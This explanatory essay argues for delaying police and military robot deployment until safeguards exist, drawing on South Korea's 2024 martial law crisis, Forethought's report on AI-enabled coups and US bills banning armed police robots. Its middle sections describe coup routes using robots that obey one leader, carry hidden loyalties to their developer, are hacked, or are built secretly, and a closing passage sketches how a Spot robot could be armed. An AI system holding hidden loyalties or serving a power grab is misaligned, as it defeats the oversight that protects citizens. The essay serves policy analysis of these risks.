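# Slowing the deployment of police and military robots to gain time for safeguards

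## The case for delay and how to measure what it gains

Slowing the deployment of police and military robots is a proposed way to keep governments dependent on human soldiers and police until safeguards exist. These safeguards are laws, oversight bodies and technical limits that stop anyone from using robotic force to seize or entrench power. The proposal concerns armed robots, meaning ground robots or drones that carry a device for killing, injuring or incapacitating people, whether a person or software steers them. Some are autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action once switched on. The proposal is motivated more by the possible use of these machines against a country's own population than by their use on battlefields abroad.

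The case for delay starts from the fact that a government needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and guards to use force on its own people, whether to block a street, run a prison or clear a parliament. They can refuse an order outright, but they usually have safer options, such as asking for it in writing, turning up late, misunderstanding it or doing the minimum. A ruler who plans something illegal has to guess beforehand how many of them will do this, and that uncertainty alone may deter him. Enforcers often obey, even when ordered to fire on a crowd, so the need for their cooperation is only a weak limit on his power. But it can still work when the courts are closed and the legislature is under siege.

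### Seoul, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which had the constitutional power to make him lift it. According to the Constitutional Court's verdict on his impeachment, available in English in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), he told the Army Special Warfare Command and others to break down the doors and "drag out the people inside" before a quorum could vote. Police sealed the compound, and some lawmakers climbed the walls to get in. The Assembly passed a resolution to lift martial law at 01:02 the next morning. The judges held that the vote was possible only because of public resistance and "the passive execution of duties by the military and police".

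Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, describes passive execution in practice. The martial law force's helicopters needed clearance from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. He asked what the flight was for, got no clear answer, and refused three times, first at 22:46. The refusals delayed the helicopters by forty minutes, to 23:40, which left the troops 82 minutes before the vote instead of about two hours. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, under orders to bring the lawmakers out, told troops to stop short of Seogang Bridge and wait. At the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the legal director and all six of her colleagues objected to a raid on the election commission's servers. A legal officer at the Army's 1st Corps advised that its orders were unlawful, and the corps sent no troops, though other corps did.

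Kwak Jong-keun, who headed the special forces, said three days afterwards that he had judged the order to drag out lawmakers illegal and had defied it, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). But in September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to nine years in prison. He was one of five commanders who received sentences of up to eighteen years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). The judges found that he had played the leading role in sending special forces into the Assembly and trying to block the vote, but gave him credit for helping investigators, according to 최 (2026) in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년"*.

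The Defence Ministry honoured Colonel Cho in 2025 for upholding constitutional values, as The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of National Defense to Commend 11 Service Members Including Cho Seonghyun* records, but in August 2026 a special prosecutor indicted him for taking part in the insurrection. The prosecution alleges that he sent counter-terrorism troops into the grounds and, even after the vote, told reinforcements at the bridge to go in and pull people out, according to 최 (2026), in *"홍장원·조성현도 내란 가담"…종합특검, 58명 기소*. Cho's defence, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, is that he thought it was an unannounced drill and held the troops at the bridge to avoid a clash. An earlier special prosecutor had viewed his conduct as passive or as a refusal, and had not charged him. His trial opened only on 12 November 2026, as 박 (2026) reported in *'서강대교 회군' 조성현 첫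 재판…法, 종합특검에 "부동의 진술조서 현출 안 돼" 지적*, so no court has yet ruled on the two accounts. The national police chief, by Won's account, did not carry out orders to arrest lawmakers. But he had sent hundreds of officers to parliament, and the Constitutional Court removed him for it, Newsday (2025) reported.

Many people slowed Yoon down, mostly by doing only some of what he wanted and doing it slowly, rather than by refusing on principle. The court that convicted the five commanders attributed the lack of direct force in one commander's operation to half-hearted field officers and soldiers, and to the citizens in their way. Even Park An-su, the army chief who served as martial law commander and was sentenced to ten years, had forbidden the special forces to use tasers and blank rounds. Yoon himself received a life sentence in February 2026 (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to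 ex-president Yoon*), and a ruling on his appeal is due in January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*).

### From loyal machines to a coup

Software that clears flights on any properly authenticated order would not have checked what the helicopters were for. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, build a general argument on this kind of difference between people and software. They define an AI-enabled coup as a seizure of power by a small group, or even one person, that uses AI systems in place of the people whose help it would otherwise need. They assume AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can run robots that fully replace soldiers.

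They begin with the point that even dictators rely on troops for force, civil servants for administration and workers for the economy. The kind of AI they assume would make it technically possible to replace those people with systems that answer to one person. Engineers would not have to build machines this way, and the three expect real pressure for robots that obey the law, but they doubt it will be enough. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can legitimately say that the army's machines should follow his orders. It is also hard to specify what a robot should do when two authorities disagree about what the law is, and a war scare can push robots into service before anyone has settled the matter. In one of their scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance about which comes first. In *Tom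 Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview for the podcast AXRP, Davidson went further and said that under current law it might be completely legal to program such robots simply to obey the commander-in-chief.

A plotter may not need control of most of the army, which matters a good deal for any partial ban. Davidson follows Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers do not want to shoot each other and do want to end up on the winning side. The plotter therefore takes the radio station and a few buildings and announces that the coup has succeeded, which becomes true if nobody opposes it. Davidson thinks that 10% of an automated force could be enough, provided that the other 90% defaults to doing nothing in a confused crisis. The report notes that a few battalions have sufficed in past coups. The machines would also keep the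 winner in power afterwards. Strikes lose their force once AI does the work, and a ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped him.

One objection to delay is that robots might refuse illegal orders more reliably than frightened conscripts, or than some of the generals now in prison in Seoul. Forethought's researchers do not deny this. A later Forethought piece, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, favours "law-following AI", which developers train to follow the law rather than just instructions. It also notes that AI systems leave records which other systems can check for suspicious behaviour. If engineers and legislators get this right, an automated force could be safer than a human one. The danger is that the robots will arrive before the safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors say that protections must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully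 assist a coup. They mainly recommend rules, audits, buying from several suppliers and a cap on how much robotic force one person may direct, and delay would allow more time to put these measures in place.

Delaying deployment would leave some routes to a coup open. The report describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI: robots that openly obey one leader; robots with a hidden loyalty to someone else, such as the head of the company that developed them; robots that a plotter hacks; and a new force that a small group builds quickly and in secret. The first three work only if the state has already deployed robots, so keeping robots out of service blocks them. The fourth does not need the state's robots. A ban on armed robots also would not hinder a president who used AI for surveillance, propaganda and the targeting of opponents, and wore down the courts and the legislature without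 using robots.

### The safeguard window and the three levers

The safeguard window is the time between the arrival of AI that can do most human work and the arrival of robots that can replace human enforcers. During that time, auditors and legislators could use very capable AI to help test military systems and draft rules, while people still carried the weapons. Nobody knows how long the window will last. Robots need factories and parts as well as software, which suggests a gap of some years, but it could be very short. Davidson and his co-authors cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, and that this could fall below $1 once production scales up. They also warn that AI that automates research might produce many capabilities at around the same time.

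Safeguards take a long time to put in place. After the martial law crisis of December 2024, South Korea had about as strong a reason as any country could have to give soldiers a legal right to refuse unlawful orders. According to Asia News Network's *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*, the Defence Ministry proposed in November 2025 that personnel could refuse clearly illegal orders without being penalised. Opposition lawmakers objected that this could disrupt the chain of command, and in February 2026, fourteen months after the crisis, the ministry proposed a revised text about raising objections. All this was for a change to one article of a law about human beings. Forethought's list of safeguards for robots includes limits on how much autonomous force one person can command, authorisation by several people at once, geofencing (software that stops a machine from operating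 outside set areas), and logs that oversight bodies can inspect. Most of these need engineering as well as legislation.

Governments can delay the deployment of robots in three ways while safeguards are developed. A use ban forbids an agency to use robots in specified ways, even if it may own them. A procurement limit restricts what an agency may buy, through a rule or a budget condition. An export restriction limits sales of robots, parts or software to foreign buyers. It does not protect the exporting country's own citizens, and it delays a foreign ruler only if no other seller provides what was restricted.

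None of the three stops research. A halt to research would push back the date at which capable robots exist anywhere, but it would be expensive and very hard to enforce, because much of the same work on movement and vision serves warehouses and hospitals. A delay in purchase lets the technology mature but keeps the robots out of police and army depots, so a ruler who scraps the limit must still order the machines, pay for them, wait for delivery and train people to run them. A delay in domestic use is weaker, because the machines may already be in the depot. A law-abiding police chief will leave them there, but a president in the middle of a coup is already breaking more serious laws, and the limit then depends on a human enforcer, whoever holds the keys to the depot.

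### Measuring the gain

Colonel Kim's forty minutes mattered because enough lawmakers reached the chamber in time to use them. If a quorum had already been there, or had needed until morning to assemble, his refusals might have changed nothing. Similarly, delaying police and military robots may achieve nothing if safeguards are already in place or cannot be ready before the delay ends.

Let *R* be the year in which, without any restriction, robots could replace enough human enforcers for a ruler to manage without the rest. Let *S* be the year in which safeguards are ready, and suppose a restriction moves the arrival of the robots back by *d* years. If *S* falls in or before *R*, the safeguards were on time anyway. If *S* falls after *R* + *d*, the robots still come first. The delay helps only when

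*R* < *S* ≤ *R* + *d*.

Nobody knows *R* or *S*, so the gain from a delay is the probability that this condition holds. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Safeguards are ready | Share of futures | With a two-year delay | With a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| on time | 30% | no help needed | no help needed |
| up to two years late | 20% | rescued | rescued |
| two to five years late | 20% | still too late | rescued |
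| later than that, or never | 30% | still too late | still too late |

In 20% of futures, safeguards arrive in time only because of a two-year delay. A five-year delay raises that share to 40%. The gain averages ten percentage points a year over the first two years and just under seven over the next three. In the other 60% of futures, society bears the full burden of the five-year delay without benefit, because the safeguards would have arrived in time anyway or would still arrive too late.

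A rescued future is one in which safeguards exist when the robots arrive. Rescuing a future doesn't necessarily prevent a coup, since there might never have been one, and the safeguards might fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that robots without safeguards lead to a takeover in one future out of twenty, and that safeguards halve the risk. Rescuing 40% of futures then lowers the overall chance of a takeover by one percentage point. Someone who expects the resulting regime to last indefinitely, which Davidson and his co-authors think is possible, may consider that reduction worth the delay, while someone who expects it to fall like earlier regimes may not.

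### What shrinks it

The simplest way to undermine a delay is to evade it. An agency can buy through another agency, call an armed drone a surveillance drone, or borrow machines from a force that the rule does not cover. Even a small gap in coverage can do disproportionate damage, because a minority of a country's armed personnel can be enough for a successful coup. A ban that covers four-fifths of those personnel leaves out a fifth, twice the share that Davidson thinks might be enough.

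A ban may also lead lawmakers to give audits and command rules lower priority, because the problem looks solved. If the ban itself makes safeguards *s* years later, a delay of *d* years gains only *d* − *s* years. In the invented example, suppose a five-year delay makes safeguards three years later. Safeguards would then be ready in time because of the delay in 20% of futures, the same as for a two-year delay that didn't slow them. If *s* is larger than *d*, the ban does harm, because some safeguards that would have been ready before the robots arrived no longer are. A ban could instead speed up safeguards if it has a fixed expiry date that lawmakers treat as a deadline.

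A ban can last much longer than the delay *d* it produces, because agencies may rush to deploy robots when it ends. Suppose robots could replace enforcers in year 10, a ban runs from year 3 to year 12, and agencies then need a year to buy and deploy the machines. Replacement becomes possible in year 13, so a nine-year ban produces a three-year delay. If the army already owns suitable robots for use abroad and can bring them home in a week, the delay is about two years. A ban that expires in year 8 probably produces no delay. A rush is also dangerous because it removes the stage in which police forces acquire a few robots at a time and make their mistakes on a small scale, where legislators can learn from them.

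These losses add up. Suppose a restriction should provide five years of delay, but fast catch-up removes one year and complacency another, leaving three. If the futures in the two-to-five-year band are spread evenly across it, three years of delay rescue about 27%. If evasion defeats the ban a quarter of the time, the figure falls to 20%, the same as for a two-year delay with no losses. Even 20% is too high, because when evasion succeeds, lawmakers have slowed their work while the ban delays nothing, and some safeguards that would have been just in time now come too late.

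Real restrictions are statutes, budget lines and contracts, which don't give values for *R* and *S*. Four questions about their texts can help estimate both. Does the restriction cover buying robots or only using them, and every armed robot or only autonomous ones? Which bodies are exempt, and do they have enough robots between them to carry out a coup? Who can undo the restriction, how quickly, and would the person most tempted to misuse the robots make that decision? What harm could it do, either in emergencies where an officer has to go in instead of a robot or, as Forethought concedes of its own proposals, by weakening a democracy against foreign rivals?

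## City and state bans on armed police robots

In 2016 a gunman in Dallas shot and killed five police officers and barricaded himself in a building. CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* recounts that the police killed him with a bomb attached to a robot. Har and Lauer (2022) report in the Associated Press article *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* that no police force had killed a suspect with a robot before. Years later the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, still called it the only such killing in the country.

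The machine was a wheeled bomb-squad robot. People decided to arm it, drove it to the gunman and set off the charge, and any of them could have refused. Using the robot only meant that no officer had to go in after him. But the case shows a weakness in controlling armed robots through purchasing rules, because the police had not bought an armed robot. They had attached a bomb to one they used for bomb disposal. Only a ban on such use could have prevented this, and only if the officers had obeyed it after five of their colleagues had been killed.

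### San Francisco changes its mind

In 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, considered whether to let police use robots for deadly force. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that equipment police reserve for extreme cases tends to end up in everyday use, and cited military-grade Predator drones flying over protests as an example. The supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3. About a week later, they reversed themselves and banned deadly force by robot after what Governing, a magazine about state and local government, calls community pushback.

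Public anger can evidently push local politicians to pass a ban very quickly. Such a ban may not last, because a board that can change its mind in a week could do so again after another attack like the one in Dallas. The rule is also narrow, since it forbids police to use robots to kill but not to fire pepper spray or rubber bullets.

San Francisco's police began flying drones regularly in 2024. *EFF to San Francisco Police* (Lipton and Hussain, 2026) reports that their use has since outgrown the department's written policy and escaped local and state oversight. According to Lipton and Hussain, the department made about 350 deployments in 2024, more than 1,100 in the first eight months of 2025, and more than 3,500 in the first five months of 2026, a rise from roughly 30 a month to 700. Surveillance flights don't breach a ban on killing, but the department now has aircraft, pilots and daily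 routines, and Dallas showed how easily police can arm an unarmed robot they already own.

### California's veto

California's legislature tried to enact a much broader ban in 2024. Assembly Bill 2681, by Assemblywoman Akilah Weber, would have made it an infraction, the lowest grade of offence, to manufacture, modify, sell, transfer or operate a robotic device equipped with a weapon. Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024) reports that the bill had no exception for police. Both chambers passed it unanimously, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2024, according to *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, a briefing by the law firm Mintz.

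Newsom wrote that he supported common-sense restrictions on drones but wanted police to keep the option of robotic force. He gave the example of armed suspects behind barricades, where police sometimes use a remotely operated robot with less-lethal weapons (those not intended to kill, such as tear gas) "to drive these suspects into the open" or to protect officers. Police Magazine wrote that his argument repeated the police lobby's almost word for word.

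That is a reasonable argument for an exception, but Newsom used it to reject the whole bill. A narrower law could have let police use robots to deliver tear gas into a barricaded room while still banning guns and explosives on them. But a robot that can drive a gunman out of a house with gas can also drive protesters out of a public building, and a government that wants to clear a crowd has more use for gas than for bombs. Anyone worried about the loss of human enforcers should therefore worry about less-lethal robots too, including those with the strongest case for ordinary police work.

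The legislature did not override the governor's veto, even though it had passed the ban unanimously and had more than enough votes to do so. Legislators apparently found it easy to vote for a ban as long as they did not have to fight the governor over it.

### Two approaches in New York

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has made a similar case for unarmed robots. In April 2023, Mayor Eric Adams brought back the department's robot dog, a remote-controlled 70-pound machine called Digidog. He said that police should send it, rather than officers, to an armed suspect inside a building, Fortune (2023) reported. The department says its robots are meant to preserve human life.

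In March 2021, New York City council members Ben Kallos and Vanessa Gibson proposed a bill to prohibit the NYPD from using, or threatening to use, armed robots. The bill was fifteen lines long and probably the first of its kind in the country, according to Wood in *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*. Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended the bill as a model for governments around the world, but it did not become law.

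Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced the Asimov Act, a successor to the 2021 bill, on 30 April 2026. It is named after the science-fiction writer whose fictional robots may not injure human beings. According to the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 871* (2026), the act would prohibit the NYPD from using or threatening to use a robot armed with a weapon, and from using any robot in a way "substantially likely to cause physical injury". The 2021 bill had set a higher threshold of harm. Gutiérrez told CBS News that she did not want robot dogs to "take the place of a police officer". This is close to the concern about human enforcers, although she presented the bill as a precaution rather than an attack on the department.

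NYPD policy already forbids officers to arm robots. Eleni Manis of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against police surveillance, told CBS News that the bill would make this permanent. A later council could still repeal the law, but only by a public vote, whereas the department drafts its own policies. According to NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), the department wrote a separate policy for its tactical robots in February 2026 because a new city law required it.

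Gutiérrez's bill does not apply to drones, so their use would still depend on departmental policy. At a council hearing in February 2025, Deputy Commissioner Michael Gerber testified that the NYPD did not allow anyone to use a drone as a weapon under any circumstances. But some of its drones can break glass in emergencies or drop objects, such as a buoy to a swimmer in distress, according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's use of drones and their capabilities* (2025). These are sensible uses, but they mean that the department owns aircraft that can carry a load and release it over a person, and the council would regulate robot dogs without covering those aircraft. If San Francisco is any guide, police will come to rely heavily on drones.

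The bill went to the council's Committee on Public Safety. By June 2026, intro.nyc's page *Jennifer Gutiérrez* listed six sponsors out of 51 council members. There is no sign that the bill has advanced since.

At state level, Senator Jabari Brisport and Assembly member Marcela Mitaynes have sponsored a far stricter bill, S3049 in the Senate and A7180 in the Assembly. *An Act to amend the executive law* (New York State Assembly, 2025) defines a robot as an object or system that senses, processes and acts to some degree, whether a computer or a remote human operates it, which includes drones. It defines a weapon as any device designed to inflict physical injury, "including nonlethal injury". The bill forbids police agencies to authorise the use of an armed robot, or the use of any robot "in any manner that can potentially cause injury". It also forbids surveillance by robot, which it defines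 as any observation or monitoring of civilians, and it allows no exceptions to any of these bans.

Taken literally, the state bill would ban nearly everything that police do with robots. A 70-pound machine on a staircase can potentially cause injury. A robot that carries a camera into a building to find a gunman is observing a civilian, so Adams's unarmed Digidog would be illegal in the situation he described. The city bill's phrase "substantially likely" avoids that result but leaves room for arguments about what is likely. The state bill's breadth may help explain its slow progress. Legislators have introduced it in every session since 2021 (New York State Senate, 2021), and the current version was in the Senate's Codes Committee at its last recorded action, on 7 January 2026, according to LegiList's *S 3049* (2025).

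New York legislators have also proposed a milder bill, aimed mainly at civilians. It would let government officials operate armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when there is an imminent, deadly threat, according to the New York State Senate's text of the bill. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project called it an "important step" but wanted more action against police use of robots for surveillance, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

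### The text of the Massachusetts bill

The milder New York bill closely resembles one in Massachusetts, which Mintz describes as the most developed and furthest advanced in the country. Sponsors first introduced the Massachusetts bill in 2023 with support from the robot maker Boston Dynamics, but it failed that session. The House passed the current version, H.5444, by 155 to 1 on 20 May 2026, according to Speaker Ron Mariano's statement *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). Representative Michael Day argued for the bill by citing a Tennessee man caught preparing to attack an energy substation with a drone bomb and an Arizona teenager who had planned to detonate an explosive on a drone at a Pride parade, the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported.

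The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) defines a "robotic device" as any machine that can move, navigate or fly and that works at a distance from the person who operates or supervises it, whether it follows commands, responds to sensor data or does both. This covers remote-controlled and autonomous machines alike, so nobody has to prove whether a person or software chose the target. That is useful because a software update could turn one kind into the other without any visible change. The Act defines a "weapon" as any device meant to kill, incapacitate or physically injure someone, or to threaten such harm, including firearms, chemical irritants, kinetic impact projectiles (such as rubber bullets), lasers and explosives.

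The main offence is to knowingly manufacture, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robotic device equipped with a weapon. A first offence carries two and a half to five years in state prison, or eighteen months to two and a half years in a house of correction (county jail). An offender must serve at least eighteen months before becoming eligible for probation or parole. A second offence carries five to seven years, a third seven to ten, and any later offence ten to fifteen.

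H.5444's ban on possession matters more to the case for delay than the length of its jail sentences. A ban on use alone would still let a department stockpile armed robots, which H.5444 would make illegal. The bill also allows any individual to sue for damages or an injunction over a violation, so someone could plausibly go to court over possession before the police had used the robots on anybody. Such a suit may be a more practical remedy than prosecution, because it is hard to imagine many prosecutors charging a police chief with an offence that carries a mandatory eighteen months in jail.

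Police may possess or operate an armed robot only for a few purposes. They may use one to destroy, defuse or dispose of explosives, or to destroy property if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, which would cover blowing open a door to reach a hostage. A further clause permits testing and training, but it refers to the property clause and to itself and omits explosives, apparently by mistake. Read literally, the clause does not let a bomb squad practise with an armed robot that it could use on a real bomb.

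Summaries of the bill make these permissions look wider than they are. Police could use weaponised robots "for bomb disposal or imminent threats", according to Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026). The bill's text lets police use the robots to destroy property when there is an imminent threat, but no clause lets them attack the person who poses it. A repeat of Dallas would therefore seem to be a crime, and so would using the gas-carrying robot that Newsom wanted to protect. The clause may leave a loophole, because it doesn't limit who can be near the property. A department could claim that it was only demolishing the wall a gunman was hiding behind. A court might well reject that claim, but the robot, its explosive charge and its trained operator would all have been there legally.

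A separate clause forbids anyone, "whether or not acting under color of law", to use a robotic device to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone, or physically restrain or try to restrain a person. Acting under color of law means acting with real or apparent official authority, so the clause covers police officers, and it applies even if the robot is unarmed. The permissions for explosives and property do not extend to restraining people, so the police could not lawfully seize someone with a robot. A first offence carries up to two and a half years in a house of correction, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, and repeat offenders face up to ten years in prison.

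The ban on using robots to restrain people may be the most inconvenient part of the bill for a government that wants to do without human enforcers. Much coercion consists of arresting people, moving them and keeping them in cells. A police force that may not use robots for any of this will need officers, however good its robots become, and officers can be slow or refuse. But the bill doesn't define restraint. The ban clearly covers a robot that grips someone's arm. It is much less clear whether it covers a row of robots blocking a street, which is one of the first jobs a government would give them.

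The warrant rule adds less than it seems to. Police would need a warrant to send an armed robot onto private property, or to use it for surveillance or tracking, wherever an officer would need a warrant to do the same. According to the Athol Daily News, Day described the rule as covering any drone or robot, but the text applies only to those carrying a weapon or a disrupter, the device bomb squads use to break a bomb apart. It does not cover an ordinary camera drone. Every quarter, agencies would also report each use of an armed or disrupter-carrying device, with its date, target, purpose, legal ground and any warrant, and the state would publish the information once a year. These reports could help legislators write longer-term safeguards, but they would not record an officer's use of an unarmed robot to hold somebody down.

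### The exemption for soldiers

The bill exempts the United States Department of Defense and the Massachusetts National Guard, the state's part-time military force. Defence companies are exempt for robots covered by their Defense Department contracts or by a waiver from the state's attorney general, who may also grant waivers for education, entertainment and research into stopping unauthorised weaponisation. The military exemption lifts the ban on restraining people as well as the ban on weapons. Guard units would need no warrant under the bill and would file no reports. The exemption applies whatever a unit is doing, whether training for war abroad or facing a crowd in Boston.

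In Seoul, police sealed the National Assembly's compound while soldiers tried to clear the building. If a governor or president tried the same thing at the Massachusetts State House with H.5444 in force, the police at the gates would still be people, and some might let legislators through. That is worth something, since lawmakers in Seoul had to get past the police before they could vote. But the National Guard could still send armed robots into the building without breaking this law. Tom Davidson has argued that a small part of an automated force could be enough for a coup if everybody else did nothing, and police officers who did act would have little chance against military robots.

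A ban that covers police but not soldiers does less to prevent a national coup, because it leaves the more dangerous force unrestricted. American police belong to thousands of separate departments under mayors, sheriffs and governors, and a plotter would have to win over many of them, whereas the armed forces answer to one commander-in-chief. A police ban is more useful against a governor or mayor who wants to abuse power, or against a new regime that has taken the capital and needs police for daily repression. Such a regime would ignore the ban, but it would still have to buy the robots and train people to run them.

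Massachusetts may have little choice but to exempt the Defense Department from the ban, since a state has limited power over federal forces, but it can decide how the ban applies to its own National Guard. Legislators could exempt the Guard for war and training and keep the ban for duty among civilians at home. Mintz links the permitted uses to the growing importance of robots to national defence, a reason that hardly applies to crowd control.

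The bill does more against a small group that secretly builds a robot force, one of the routes to a coup that Forethought's researchers described. Making or owning a single armed robot would be a crime, so the authorities could step in long before they could prove a plot. But defence contractors are the companies best able to build such a force, and their exemption would give them a legal reason to have armed robots on the premises. New York's police bills do not address secret robot forces.

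After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means, where it remained on 16 July 2026, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's page on its progress. The committee also had a Senate companion bill, Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies*. Mintz thought H.5444 had a realistic chance, alone or as part of an economic development bill, but would probably have to pass before formal sessions ended on 31 July. No Senate vote appears to have followed. On 30 November, Guariglia (2026) still wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, an article for EFF, that Americans had "no laws protecting them" from police with armed drones and robots. A single member's objection can stop a bill in the informal sessions held since July, and H.5444 lapses when the two-year legislature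 ends in January 2027.

### EFF's requirements

EFF had published its requirements for a ban in June, in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026). EFF says a ban must cover both drones and ground robots and explicitly prevent them from doing any bodily harm, whether by deadly force or by less-lethal force such as pepper spray, tasers, rubber bullets and "kinetic strikes". It also says cities and states should not buy weaponised machines. EFF considers San Francisco's rule inadequate because it covers only deadly force. The table applies these requirements to each text and shows who would have to obey it.

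| Text | Covers drones | Bars deadly force | Bars less-lethal force | Bars purchase | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco policy, 2022 | doubtful | yes | no | no | city police |
| California AB 2681, vetoed | yes | yes, from a mounted weapon | yes, from a mounted weapon | in effect, by banning sale | civilians and police |
| New York City's Asimov Act | no | yes | yes | no | NYPD |
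| New York State S3049/A7180 | yes | yes | yes | no | police agencies |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | yes | yes, from a mounted weapon | yes, from a mounted weapon | yes, except for the permitted police uses | civilians and police, but not the military or the Guard |

San Francisco's entry for drones is doubtful because the 2022 policy governed the robots listed in it, and the police began flying drones regularly only two years later. New York State's bill is the strictest about harm, but it would let a police department buy and store any number of armed robots. The California and Massachusetts measures restrict ownership and trade, which does more to prevent stockpiling, but their definitions depend on a weapon being mounted on the robot. The Massachusetts bill might not cover a police drone that an officer flies into someone's face, because the drone carries no weapon and restrains nobody.

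The company Campus Guardian Angel planned to test drones in Georgia and Florida schools in autumn 2026. The drones swarm around a school shooter, crash into him and can fire irritants. EFF objects that nobody has shown that this works on a real attacker, that the demonstrations use stationary mannequins, and that a shooter who fires at a drone may hit people fleeing behind it. The irritants would make such a drone illegal in Massachusetts. Without them, a court there would have to decide whether a drone designed to hit someone is itself a weapon. Neither of New York's police bills would apply, because the company is not a police agency.

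Police resist restrictions on robots' use of less-lethal force more openly than any other requirement, and Newsom gave such restrictions as his reason for vetoing California's bill. Yet H.5444 would also make gas-carrying police robots illegal, and all but one of the House members who voted supported it. Unlike California's bill, it lets police keep bomb-disposal robots and a way to blow open doors, which may have been enough to prevent a dispute. The exemption for soldiers presumably helped too.

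EFF wrote its requirements for police, so a law could meet all of them and still leave the National Guard free to put armed robots on the streets. The requirements also don't cover what should be done in the time a ban gains. Neither H.5444 nor New York State's bill has an expiry date or directs anyone to prepare the command limits and technical controls that would make armed robots safer later. H.5444 comes closest, with a clause requiring the state's secretary of public safety to write rules for the permitted police uses, but the Guard would be exempt from those rules too.

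## Limits on what police may buy, and the benefits given up

City and state bans mostly govern local police, but federal agencies buy robots too. On 27 August 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, published a plan in a public database of planned purchases to spend $1 million to $2 million on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026) reports that ICE would take no competing bids, under a simplified procedure for off-the-shelf goods, and had listed the robots as miscellaneous general purpose machinery. The work would take place at Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, but the entry gave no reason for the location.

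A separate market-research notice the next day set out draft specifications but did not guarantee an order (Caldwell, 2026, *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push*). By 29 September, ICE had a contract for robots to search hazardous places such as tunnels at the Mexican border (Terpstra, 2026, *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'*). The purchase went from public forecast to contract in at most 33 days. Massachusetts legislators, by contrast, have been considering their bill on armed robots since 2023.

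Depending on the price, the money would buy ICE somewhere between four and 26 robots, far too few to replace its officers. *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) reports that Spot starts at around $100,000 and that the Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of theirs with add-ons. The Next Web gives an older list price of about $75,000. ICE is not the first federal buyer. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives sought legged robots for its tactical teams to use in "the execution of high-risk warrants", according to its solicitation (ATF, 2024). It awarded a contract worth up to $1,851,078 in July 2025, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts.

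ICE spent at least eight times as much that August on gloves that give electric shocks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it paid $16.7 million for 6,000 pairs to control detainees and protesters who resist. Sixteen senators had asked ICE hours earlier to drop the purchase. The gloves may be the more immediate danger to the people ICE arrests, but each pair works only if an officer is willing to grab someone and press the button.

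### What it takes to arm a Spot

Spot weighs 75 pounds, climbs stairs and carries cameras that cover every direction. It can open doors with an optional arm, but it cannot attack as a police dog does (Barr, *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs*, 2026). It can walk a mapped route by itself, but in a standoff an operator with a tablet makes the decisions. ICE said the robot would not replace officers or human judgement, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026). A senior official told NBC News the robots would not make arrests, according to Berkemeyer in the Daily Wire, a conservative outlet.

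Arming a Spot robot would require adding a weapon, a mount and a way to fire it remotely. The robot already has legs, cameras and a link to an operator, and Boston Dynamics sells it with software interfaces and attachments for other equipment. In 2021 the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Spot and let members of the public steer it over the internet. Releasing gas or an explosive would take less engineering than MSCHF's project, though accurate shooting would take more. An autonomous weapon would also need software to pick out people and decide when to fire, which an agency could install on a robot it already owned.

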